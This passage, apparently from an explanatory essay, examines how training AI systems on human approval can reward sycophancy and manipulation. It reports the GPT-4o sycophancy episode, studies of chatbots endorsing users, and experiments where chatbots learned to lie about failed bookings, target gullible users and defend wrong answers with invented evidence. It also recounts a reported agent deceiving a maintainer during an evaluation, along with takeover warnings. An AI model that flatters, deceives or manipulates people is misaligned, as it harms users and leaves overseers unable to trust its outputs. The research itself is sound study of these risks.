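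In *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy* (Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti, 2026), participants chose between an inefficient status quo and a reform that would have made them better off. A tax designed to discourage harmful behaviour got only 27.5 percent support. Adding "priority" incentives, which make a reform attractive even to voters who misjudge how others will adapt, raised support to 41.7 percent. A reform that relied entirely on these incentives got 70 percent. Most of the difference came from participants with biased beliefs.

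This is encouraging because the designers did not have to correct voters' beliefs to get a good rule passed. But it also shows how much support can depend on how a rule's incentives look to people who misunderstand its effects. A planner trained to win votes might learn to design rules, good or bad, that appeal to these people.

Other experiments have tested memory. *Sources of Bias in Retrospective Decision Making* (Huber, Hill and Lenz, 2012) reports games in which about 4,000 people judged fictional politicians by the payments they received. Players gave too much weight to recent payments, especially when rhetoric encouraged them to focus on the present. They also let the result of an unrelated lottery affect their judgement.

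Giving more weight to recent payments was a mistake in this experiment, because Huber and colleagues had told participants to weigh all the payments equally and had given them a financial reason to do so. Outside the laboratory, it can make sense to give more weight to recent events. An official may have learned on the job or grown careless, and last year's performance is then a better guide to next year's than the average over the term.

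Hart and Matthews (2023) ran eleven experiments that let people form judgements freely as information arrived, a process they argue earlier experiments cut short. They found clear recency bias but little support for "blind retrospection", the idea that voters reward and punish governments for events beyond their control. Recency bias therefore seems real, though voters may be less gullible than some earlier work implied. The bias is harder to find in the studies of disaster relief and economic growth, where voters responded to several years of a government's record.

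### From officials to AI planners

Delay and hidden effects cause the same problem for any system that depends on votes. Suppose a planner runs a shared fund that has a 1 in 20 chance each month of losing 50 coins, an average loss of 2.5 coins a month. A safeguard that costs 1 coin a month would prevent this. If people vote each month for whichever scheme has just paid out more, the scheme without the safeguard wins in 19 months out of 20. A planner trained to maximise its average share of the votes would drop the safeguard, although this costs the group 1.5 coins a month on average. DeepMind's game avoided these problems because players experienced the results of both schemes before they voted.

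Pandering could be worse in a planner than in a politician. The mayor in the levee example got some satisfaction from doing the right thing, which could outweigh a small risk of losing office. A planner trained only on votes gets no reward for being right. If people who have not learned the outcome support the popular choice, and people who have learned it support the right one, the planner wins more votes by pandering whenever q is below 1/2. For the mayor, the threshold was 1/6. Training can also favour the popular choice even if the planner never computes how that choice affects welfare.

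In politics, an opposition party wants voters to hear about the neglected pipes, and a journalist may get a front-page story out of them, so voters are more likely to learn the truth in time. People who vote on an AI planner's rules have no such help unless somebody provides it, for instance by telling them the consequences or delaying the vote until the consequences appear. Political campaigns can also mislead people, however, and party loyalty can lead voters to excuse failures they do see.

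Politicians also have only a few elections in which to learn which kinds of neglect voters will overlook. Brender and Drazen's results suggest that some misjudge voters and run deficits that don't help them get re-elected. A planner can run millions of simulated votes, so it is more likely to find whatever its model of voters rewards. Real voters may catch on to a trick after an election or two, but a fixed model of their past votes will keep rewarding it until someone retrains the model on new votes.

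## Chatbots and feeds tuned to people's reactions

People usually rate a chatbot's answer soon after reading it, before they can find out whether the advice was good. Voters face much the same problem when they have to judge a mayor before a flood tests the levee. Researchers have begun to compare such ratings with other evidence of how the answers affect people.

### How ratings shape a chatbot

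Developers use people's reactions to train a chatbot and to decide whether to release it. In training, the reactions help set the reward, usually through a reward model, but they are now one of several inputs. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company also considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its written rules for model behaviour. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, add that developers often train on synthetic data generated from such rules, although human feedback is still central.

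Before a release, OpenAI runs an A/B test in which a small number of users try the new version. The company looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers they choose, and how they use the chatbot. A chatbot that has learned in training to please people can therefore pass this test by pleasing them.

The main concern is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users more than is warranted. If people rate flattering answers above candid ones, both training and testing will favour flattery unless something else in the process counts against it.

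### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update on 24 and 25 April 2025 that made GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The company said the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

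Giving more weight to user ratings can make a chatbot favour flattery even if users' tastes stay the same. In an invented example, a user asks about a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 8 out of 10 on the primary signal and 5 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If ratings make up a fifth of the total, the candid answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If they make up half, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5.

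OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' approval, despite the testers' doubts, and now calls this the wrong decision.

Two days after completing the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

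OpenAI then changed how it approves releases. It added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a release over behaviour or personality problems even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes to let volunteers try a model early. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had already promised to change its training and the model's instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy.

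OpenAI did not give up on user ratings, noting that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. The episode does not settle whether it is, because OpenAI changed several things at once and calls its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI's accounts did not measure users' welfare, but they do show that a version can do well on approval while having a fault that its developer considers serious enough to withdraw it.

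### How often chatbots side with the user

The problem extended beyond one update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 AI models on questions about people's personal lives and measured how often the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. Their material included 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts. They chose only forum posts whose writers the community had judged to be at fault.

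One of those writers had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree because a park had no bins. The forum's answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable". On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of these cases. They also endorsed 47 percent of the potentially harmful acts.

The study's best-known result is that models affirmed users "49% more often than humans". The figure is a gap in percentage points, though Scientific American, in *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, took it to mean that a chatbot is 49 percent more likely than a person to affirm the user. On the requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39 percent of the time and models averaged about 87 percent, which is a gap of 48 points but more than twice the human rate. On the forum posts,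 the gap was 51 points, and the human rate was zero because the researchers had selected only posts where people did not endorse the user's action.

These percentages also leave out most of the answers. The researchers counted only answers that explicitly endorsed or rejected the user's action, because human annotators could not reliably tell implicit endorsement from neutrality. The table below includes every answer to the requests for advice, using counts from the study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

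| | Explicitly endorsed the action | Explicitly rejected it | Implicit or neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 12% | 19% | 68% |
| Average of 11 models | 25% | 3% | 72% |

Models still endorsed users' actions about twice as often as people did, though two of the smaller models were no more likely than people to do so. People explicitly rejected the user's action about six times as often as the models did. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, so the results do not cover the latest models.

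Users may find this kind of agreement hard to notice. In an example from Stanford University (2026), a user had pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied that these actions "seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. This reply gave the deception a respectable motive in fairly neutral language, without saying the user was right.

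The human answers may have been unusually blunt, because they came from professional advice columnists and the writers of highly rated online comments, none of whom had to face the person afterwards. Meng (2026) accepts the main findings but questions the comparison with these answers in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*. In *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Simanaitis (2026) quotes Meng's point that people are sycophantic in ordinary social life too.

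Cheng and colleagues reply in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that no single human baseline is right, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and neutral outsiders, often all at once. For their baseline, they chose people with no stake in the conflict because users often expect a chatbot to be neutral. They got similar results with paid online workers, but they leave open whether comparing the models with people close to the user would make the gap larger or smaller. Meng's objection weakens the claim that chatbots are more sycophantic than people in general, but it matters less for whether people reward the agreement they get.

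### What an agreeable chatbot does to a conflict

Cheng and colleagues tested this in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict in which online commenters had judged them to be in the wrong. In one case, they had announced a pregnancy at a family Christmas three weeks after the host had a miscarriage. They then read an answer that either took their side or told them they were wrong.

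In the third experiment, participants described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers told the chatbot to treat the participant's behaviour as either "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or the opposite, and to be polite in both cases. The table shows how ratings after agreeable answers differed from those after critical ones, in points on a seven-point scale.

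| Experiment | Participants | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with an answer said to come from an AI or a person | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they already had a view of what had happened. But people in the live chat still rated the agreeable chatbot's answers 0.46 points higher for quality. They also trusted it more and were 0.61 points more willing to use it again for similar questions. Participants who had imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person in it. Half of those who had read an agreeable answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had read a critical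 one.

People rated the answer lower when told that an AI wrote it than when they thought a person had, but it influenced their judgement of the conflict just as much. A warm tone made no difference to that judgement either. The effects were stronger among people who considered the adviser objective. In written comments after the live chat, people called the agreeable chatbot objective or unbiased about as often as the critical one.

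The experiments had no neutral condition, so they do not show how much of the difference came from agreement. In the live chat, the half-point difference in people's willingness to repair the conflict could have arisen because the agreeable chatbot lowered it, the critical one raised it, or both. The ratings show that people prefer support to criticism, but people might have liked balanced advice just as much. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a neutral condition and explain that people often took neutral answers as implicit support.

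It is also unclear how well the outcomes measure welfare. The researchers asked people whether they should apologise, try to make things better, or change something about themselves. In the imagined conflicts, outside judges had found the person at fault, so an apology was probably appropriate. But the researchers chose ambiguous conflicts for the live chat, so some of those participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Someone who apologises too readily might be better off scoring lower on these questions.

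No one followed the participants to see what happened to their relationships, so the experiments compare people's approval with their intentions and their judgement of themselves, not with how well their lives went. The strongest evidence concerns accuracy, because people in the imagined conflicts gave better ratings to advice that moved them further from what impartial observers thought. Any harm from that advice would fall partly on the person who never got an apology, who does not rate the chatbot.

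The experiments covered only brief exchanges. Dana Calacci, a researcher at Pennsylvania State University who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to get worse in longer conversations. If so, the effect may be larger in long conversations than in the experiments.

PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments in which agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones did the reverse. The third experiment suggested that the change in attitudes came mainly from one-sided facts, while people's enjoyment came from validation. In principle, a chatbot could sympathise with a user and still present the facts on both sides, which might preserve the enjoyment without all of the effect on beliefs. But participants tended to see agreeable chatbots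 as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased, so ratings are unlikely to show developers when a chatbot is presenting one-sided facts.

### Ratings of real conversations

Sharma and colleagues, two of them at Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, analysed 1.5 million of users' conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. AI models classified the conversations to protect users' privacy. The study looked for a harm it calls situational disempowerment, which people experience to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

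In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure someone who cares about the forest into putting economic needs first. Or it might draft a public comment that does not express what the person thinks, and the person sends it to save time.

A transcript rarely reveals someone's deeper values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They rated a conversation as severe if, for example, the chatbot confirmed a delusion or the user handed over many personal decisions. The most common severe problem was potential distortion of the user's beliefs, which appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 76,000 severe cases. The equivalent problems with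 value judgements and actions were rarer.

About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development. Software made up roughly 40 percent of all use, so a chatbot could have a high average rating even if it served people badly in the conversations that mattered most to them.

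Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, for all three kinds and consistently across subjects. This does not show that users preferred the harmful part of an answer. People who ask for reassurance or a ready-made message may be easier to satisfy than people who ask for working code, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer.

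The ratings were different where the transcript showed that the potential harm had become real:

| What had happened | Share of thumbs-ups |
|---|---|
| The user had adopted a false belief and acted on it | Above average |
| The user had acted against their own values | Well below average |
| The user had made a value judgement that was not their own | Well below average |

Regret explains much of this pattern. Some users sent a partner or relative a message the chatbot had written, then returned to tell the chatbot that the message did not sound like them and had made things worse. The researchers often identified such cases from expressions of regret, which partly accounts for the low ratings. By contrast, most of the users who had acted on false beliefs still held them. Some had ended relationships or confronted people they believed were conspiring against them.

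Ratings can therefore reveal a mistake if the user notices it and returns to report it. They are much less useful when the mistake is a false belief, because someone who still holds the belief has no reason to complain. A thumbs-up may then be evidence of how convincing the chatbot was. Asking for ratings later would help with a message the user came to regret, but it would help with a delusion only if the user had come to doubt it.

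Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would encourage these answers. They wrote 360 prompts meant to invite disempowering responses, such as requests for the chatbot to make a moral judgement for the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each prompt. The researchers then used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to pick the best answer from increasingly large sets. The share of disempowering answers among those picked did not change substantially as the sets grew.

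Using a reward model trained on more than users' immediate reactions did not make disempowering answers much more common, even when the researchers optimised harder for its scores. This is better than one might expect from the thumbs-up data. But it did not reduce disempowering answers either, although less disempowering alternatives were often available. The prompts were artificial and chosen because they were likely to elicit such answers, so the test does not show how often they would occur in practice.

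All of these results depend on Claude models judging potential harm from transcripts. More than 95 percent of the models' severity ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, which is close enough to find broad patterns but leaves room for many borderline mistakes. The researchers could not follow people from one conversation to the next, and they expect to have missed cases in which a user acted on bad advice and never mentioned it.

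The definition of disempowerment also depends on a view of welfare, one that gives weight to accurate beliefs and to living by one's own values. That view is closer to preference and objective-list accounts of welfare than to hedonism. Someone who is happier letting a chatbot decide might reject the label "disempowered". Sharma and colleagues accept that users may have given high ratings because they wanted to defer, and do not regard deference as harmful in itself. Their study comes closer to measuring welfare than a rating does, but it did not measure whether users' lives went better or worse.

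### Feeds ranked by engagement

Social media platforms often rely on reactions that involve no judgement of quality. An engagement-based feed predicts how likely a user is to like, share or reply to each post, multiplies each probability by a weight for that reaction, and ranks posts by the total. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10. A friend's news about a new job has a 20 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a reply, for a score of 0.3. An insulting post about the user's political party has a 2 percent chance of a like and a 6 percent chance of an angry reply, for a score of 0.62. The feed shows the insulting post first, even if the user would rather see the friend's news.

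In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared engagement with what users said they wanted. They asked Twitter users about tweets the platform's algorithm had selected for them and about the most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The algorithm's selection contained more emotionally charged tweets and more hostility towards the other political side. Users said these tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm had chosen.

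Milli and colleagues also measured users' stated preferences, which are not the same as welfare. What people say about a tweet may be a better guide to their interests than whether they reply to it, since it at least separates interest from outrage, but it has its own biases. When the researchers ranked tweets by these preferences, the feed contained less anger and hostility but risked reinforcing echo chambers, in which people mostly encounter views they already hold. A user might be satisfied with such a feed and still know less about what other people think.

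## When the system changes the people who judge it

A planner can win approval by giving people something they like, or by changing what they like, expect or believe. If changing people raises the score more easily than improving results does, training will favour it, whether or not the designers intended this.

### Lowering expectations

People often judge a result partly by what they expected. Suppose the members of a shared fund expect a payout of 20 coins next month, and their approval will be

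payout − w × expectation,

where w measures how much their expectations matter. The planner has time to do one thing before the payout. It can improve the scheme, which raises the payout to 23 coins, or it can publish gloomy forecasts, which lower people's expectations to 14 coins and leave the payout at 20.

| First step | Payout | Expectation | Approval if w = 1 | Approval if w = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
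| Improve the scheme | 23 | 20 | 3 | 18 |
| Publish gloomy forecasts | 20 | 14 | 6 | 16.5 |

The forecasts win more approval whenever w is above 1/2, because they lower expectations by 6 coins while the improvement adds only 3 to the payout. Choosing the forecasts leaves everyone with 3 coins less than the improvement would have given them. A planner that can only divide a fund can do little to lower expectations, but a chatbot that talks to people every day can do much more.

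The forecasts in this example were false, so people who found out might withdraw their approval. A change in taste is harder to object to, because people can acquire a new taste without being mistaken about anything.

### Wanting what one was led to want

Philosophers call a preference adaptive if someone forms it in response to the options they have. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster distinguishes the fox's change of mind, which happens without his noticing, from deliberately training oneself to want what one can get. The economist Amartya Sen made a related point about poverty. People deprived for a long time may learn to want little and to be content with it, so their contentment is poor evidence that they have enough.

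Suppose a planner closes a town's theatre to cut taxes, and 70 percent of residents object. Ten years later most of them have lost interest in plays, and 70 percent approve of the closure. The decision was bad by their old preferences but good by their new ones. A preference theorist who counts only informed preferences still has to choose between the old and the new, because residents may have known all the relevant facts both times. A hedonist would compare how much residents enjoy life with and without the theatre. An objective-list theorist might think they have lost something valuable even if they don't miss it.

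Some adapted preferences are legitimate. Someone who goes blind and comes to love music, for example, has not been cheated by the change. Donald Bruckner argues in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many such preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own endorsement distinguishes them from the rest. This seems right for the music lover, but endorsement is a weaker safeguard against a planner that can influence what people endorse.

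### Which version of a person should count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalise this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, a system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores the step. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. In their model, actions can change θ as well as the world, and different versions of the person can score the same step differently. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best according to every version the person could become.

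In one of their examples, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially scores the conspiracy theories at −100, but seeing them turns him into a believer who scores them at +100. Suppose doing nothing always scores 0. Over three steps, a system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 for showing him the material each time, so it converts him. The total would be +300 if the converted Bob scored all three steps, but −300 if the original Bob did, and in that case the system would leave him alone.

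The same numbers could describe a child who hates the first piano lesson and loves the rest. Carroll and colleagues point out that retelling such an example can make the influence seem desirable without changing the mathematics. Designers therefore cannot determine from the formal model which changes are legitimate.

They compared eight objectives and found a fault in each:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main fault |
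|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards turning people into versions that are easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end, judging everything | Ignores all earlier objections to the influence |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in views the person would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people develop further than that |
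| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with the system barred from altering how their preferences develop | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| Myopic reward | The person at the next step only | Still rewards quick tricks, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version that designers consider correct | Somebody has to decide which version is correct |
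| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

The last objective lets the system act only if every version of the person would like the results at least as much as the results of doing nothing. Among the plans that pass this test, the system picks one that cannot be improved for one version without making things worse for another. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only plan that passes.

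Even a system that judges everything by a person's initial preferences can still end up influencing that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike being one. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes.

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained on long-run engagement resemble the real-time objective. Standard chatbot training is closer to the final objective, because people rate an answer after reading it. If the answer has changed their minds, they rate it according to their new views.

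Designers might try to prevent influence by limiting how far ahead a system plans. This works in Bob's case, where converting him benefits the system only from the third step. But clickbait benefits the system immediately and loses users' trust later, so a longer planning horizon helps in that case. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

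Carroll and colleagues use tiny examples, which show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. They also assume that designers know exactly how people's preferences change, which nobody does in practice. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since the difficulty remains even with perfect knowledge. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends with changing tastes without having a theory of how to do it.

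### Steering players in simple games

The method that trained DeepMind's vote-winning planner can train a network to steer people. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) also trained a network on imitations of human players before testing it on real people, but they rewarded it for getting players to behave in particular ways instead of for winning votes.

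In the first game, people repeatedly chose between two squares and found out each time whether they had won a small reward. The network's objective was to make them prefer one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. It assigned the target's rewards to turns when people were likely to choose it, and the other square's rewards to turns when they were unlikely to choose that square. The 157 participants chose the target 70 percent of the time.

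In the second game, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and not press it when they saw a rare one. The network controlled only the timing of the rare shapes, without any information about how each person was responding. People made an average of 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

The third game was about trust. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units and could send some to the network, which got three times that amount and chose how much to return. A network trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously early on, then cut repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Another network, trained to equalise earnings, left a smaller earnings gap between the two players than random repayments did. The method worked for either purpose, and the objective the designers chose determined whether people benefited.

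How well the network steered people depended on how closely the imitation players behaved like them. In the first game, a network trained on a textbook learning algorithm got the imitation players to choose the target only 58 percent of the time. The network trained on the imitation players got them to choose it 76 percent of the time, and most of that effect carried over to people.

A later paper, *Attractor Inversion* (2026), examines how the steering happens, using very small networks whose workings researchers can inspect. In the game with two squares, it finds that the steering significantly changed only people's responses to choices that earned nothing, and it proposes a way to check reward schedules for such effects. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) adapts two of the games to test language models as players, which is relevant because developers also use AI models as raters.

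Dezfouli and colleagues did not ask people whether they approved of how the network treated them, and each reward in the first game was worth one cent. Their experiments are evidence that a network can learn from simulated players how to influence real ones, but they don't show that training a network for approval would lead it to do so.

### Training on simulated thumbs-ups

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested that more directly in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with a small chatbot that already had safety training. In each cycle, simulated users talked to it and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers retrained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

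In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. In another, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it enjoyed it at first and gave higher ratings afterwards. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, so more users tried it. Of the four settings, this one comes closest to changing the people who judge the chatbot, though Williams and colleagues call it unrealistic. In the other two, the chatbot learned to agree with extreme political views and to encourage users who wanted to use drugs, steal or be violent.

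The researchers then made only a minority of the users in the therapy-style conversations easy to influence. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from hints in their background, such as signs that they were gullible or depended on it too much. It encouraged their harmful plans but gave everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the easily influenced users were only 2 percent of the total.

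Harmful encouragement can raise the average rating even when few users are susceptible to it. Suppose it raises ratings by 0.5 among the susceptible 2 percent and lowers them by 0.5 among everyone else. Encouraging everyone lowers the average rating by 0.48, but encouraging only the susceptible users raises it by 0.01. Training can still optimise for a gain that small, while a designer looking at average ratings would hardly notice it.

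Chatbots trained this way often did no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the chatbots' scores on safety tests but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. Using AI judges to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, though the chatbots sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation instead.

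All of the users were language models, and the researchers had instructed the susceptible ones to reward harmful answers. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to find and exploit susceptible people if they exist, but not how common such people are. Williams and colleagues accept that their simulated feedback does not represent real users in every setting, but argue that it is plausible for some minorities of users and that the result requires only a small minority.

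In a randomised trial by Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), 233 people discussed financial and emotional decisions with AI agents. People moved towards harmful options more often after talking to agents with hidden aims than after talking to a neutral one. But the researchers had designed those agents to manipulate, so the trial measured people's susceptibility to manipulation and did not test what training for approval produces.

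### Answers that convince without being right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used real evaluators and fairly ordinary training. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the question-answering model, they tried two reward models, one fitted to people's general preferences between chatbots and the other to judgements of answers to this kind of question. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests of each program, because pilot evaluators had mostly relied on a few simple tests. People then judged answers from before and after training and received a bonus for judging correctly.

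| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

Training made the answers hardly any more accurate. Each question had two possible answers, and after the question-answering model was trained with the specialised reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. The model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model wrote less readable code that passed evaluators' tests but failed more demanding ones.

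The time limits probably account for part of this. Evaluators had three minutes per question, but most people would have needed about 15 minutes just to read the passage. With unlimited time they would presumably have caught more errors. But many people who rate a chatbot's answer spend even less time on it, so the limit may be fairly realistic.

Wen and colleagues measured how a system changes people's beliefs about one answer. They did not test whether months of such answers would change people's tastes or expectations, the possibility that makes adaptive preferences troubling.

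### Getting what one can measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of chatbots on human ratings while at OpenAI, described how the problem might affect a whole society. Christiano argued that machine learning will increase people's ability to "get what we can measure", which could lead to a slow catastrophe. Trial and error works best on goals with measurable results, so as AI systems take over more decisions, they will pursue easily measured goals, such as persuading someone, much more effectively than goals like helping that person find out what is true.

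Christiano expects people to notice the gap at first and correct it with better measures and rules against manipulation. In his account, the systems will later become too complex for people to understand well enough to make these corrections unaided, so they will rely on more trial and error, which again selects for something measurable. Eventually, many systems will be optimising for simple goals in ways that work against any large attempt at reform.

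In the comments on the post, Christiano gave the example of designers training AI systems to produce results that look acceptable to people on video. He thought the videos might still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, because the real problem would be too complicated for people to understand. He also thought at the time that people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

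Carl Shulman replied that a long period of partial failure would be unstable. He argued that people with fairly trustworthy AI systems would use them to build better ones and to undo damage such as manipulation by social media, and that if people had lost the power to do this, they would soon lose control altogether. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* also questions whether the slow version is likely enough to worry about, but does not present its objections as decisive.

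Christiano has since become more alarmed. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia). He and his host, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, called training on people's ratings a temporary fix, because it rewards a system for scoring well rather than for helping people. Christiano thinks better grading will help for the next few generations of models (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). But he gives no current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, under control.

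Christiano gave the example of a Claude agent that posted malicious code on a public site while attempting a task in a UK government safety evaluation. A human maintainer stood in its way, so the agent set up a second agent that posed as a user of the software and argued that the code was reasonable. The agent was trying to complete a task, not earn a rating, but it deceived the person whose approval it needed. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a related warning from Christiano that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator wants.

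According to Wells's *Driverless* (2026), Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems with goals of their own are in charge and people cannot stop them. This is a much larger claim than saying that training for approval makes approval less reliable, and the experiments on ratings give it only limited support. Even for the smaller claim, the evidence that training produces targeted manipulation comes from simulated users, and a trick that works on a language model playing a gullible person might fail on a real one. Dezfouli and colleagues found that most of their network's influence carried over from simulated players to people, but they had fitted those players to real behaviour, in a game with only two options.

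Developers can also correct their mistakes, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update within days. That correction was possible because people could recognise the flattery. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had no such sign of error and accepted most of the wrong answers to the reading questions.

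## Giving the planner a definition of welfare instead

Designers can avoid some of these problems by giving the planner a formula for welfare that leaves out approval. A planner scored on how many coins people end up with gains nothing by flattering them or lowering their expectations. But somebody has to write the formula, and the planner will follow it even if it measures welfare poorly.

### The AI Economist

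In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) trained a planner to set income taxes in a simulated economy. Four or ten workers move around a grid, collect wood and stone, trade them and build houses. Building a house earns a worker between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the worker's skill. Each worker uses reinforcement learning to raise its own utility, which increases with its coins and decreases with its labour.

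The simulation lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner chooses a rate between 0 and 100 percent for each of seven income brackets. At the end of the year, it collects the taxes and divides the money equally among the workers. It can see their incomes and the market prices but not their skills.

Training was unstable because the workers and the planner were learning at the same time, so each kept changing the problem the other had to solve. Workers who met high taxes before they had learned to earn much could also learn that work was not worth the effort. Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced labour costs gradually, then random taxes. They let the planner start optimising only once the workers had adapted to many tax schedules.

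The planner's main objective was productivity multiplied by equality. Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is

1 − (N/(N − 1)) × Gini,

where N is the number of workers and the Gini index is a standard measure of inequality. Equality is 1 if everyone has the same and 0 if one worker has everything. The table shows how an invented tax would score with four workers.

| | Without the tax | With the tax |
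|---|---|---|
| Workers' coins | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 16, 19, 26, 29 |
| Productivity | 100 | 90 |
| Equality | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Productivity × equality | 66.7 | 74.7 |

By this formula, the tax raises welfare by 12 percent, although three of the four workers lose coins and would presumably vote against it. The tax would also slightly lower the sum of logarithms used earlier to compare schemes in the investment game.

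Multiplying out the definition shows why the formula favours the tax. If Cᵢ is the number of coins worker i has, the objective equals

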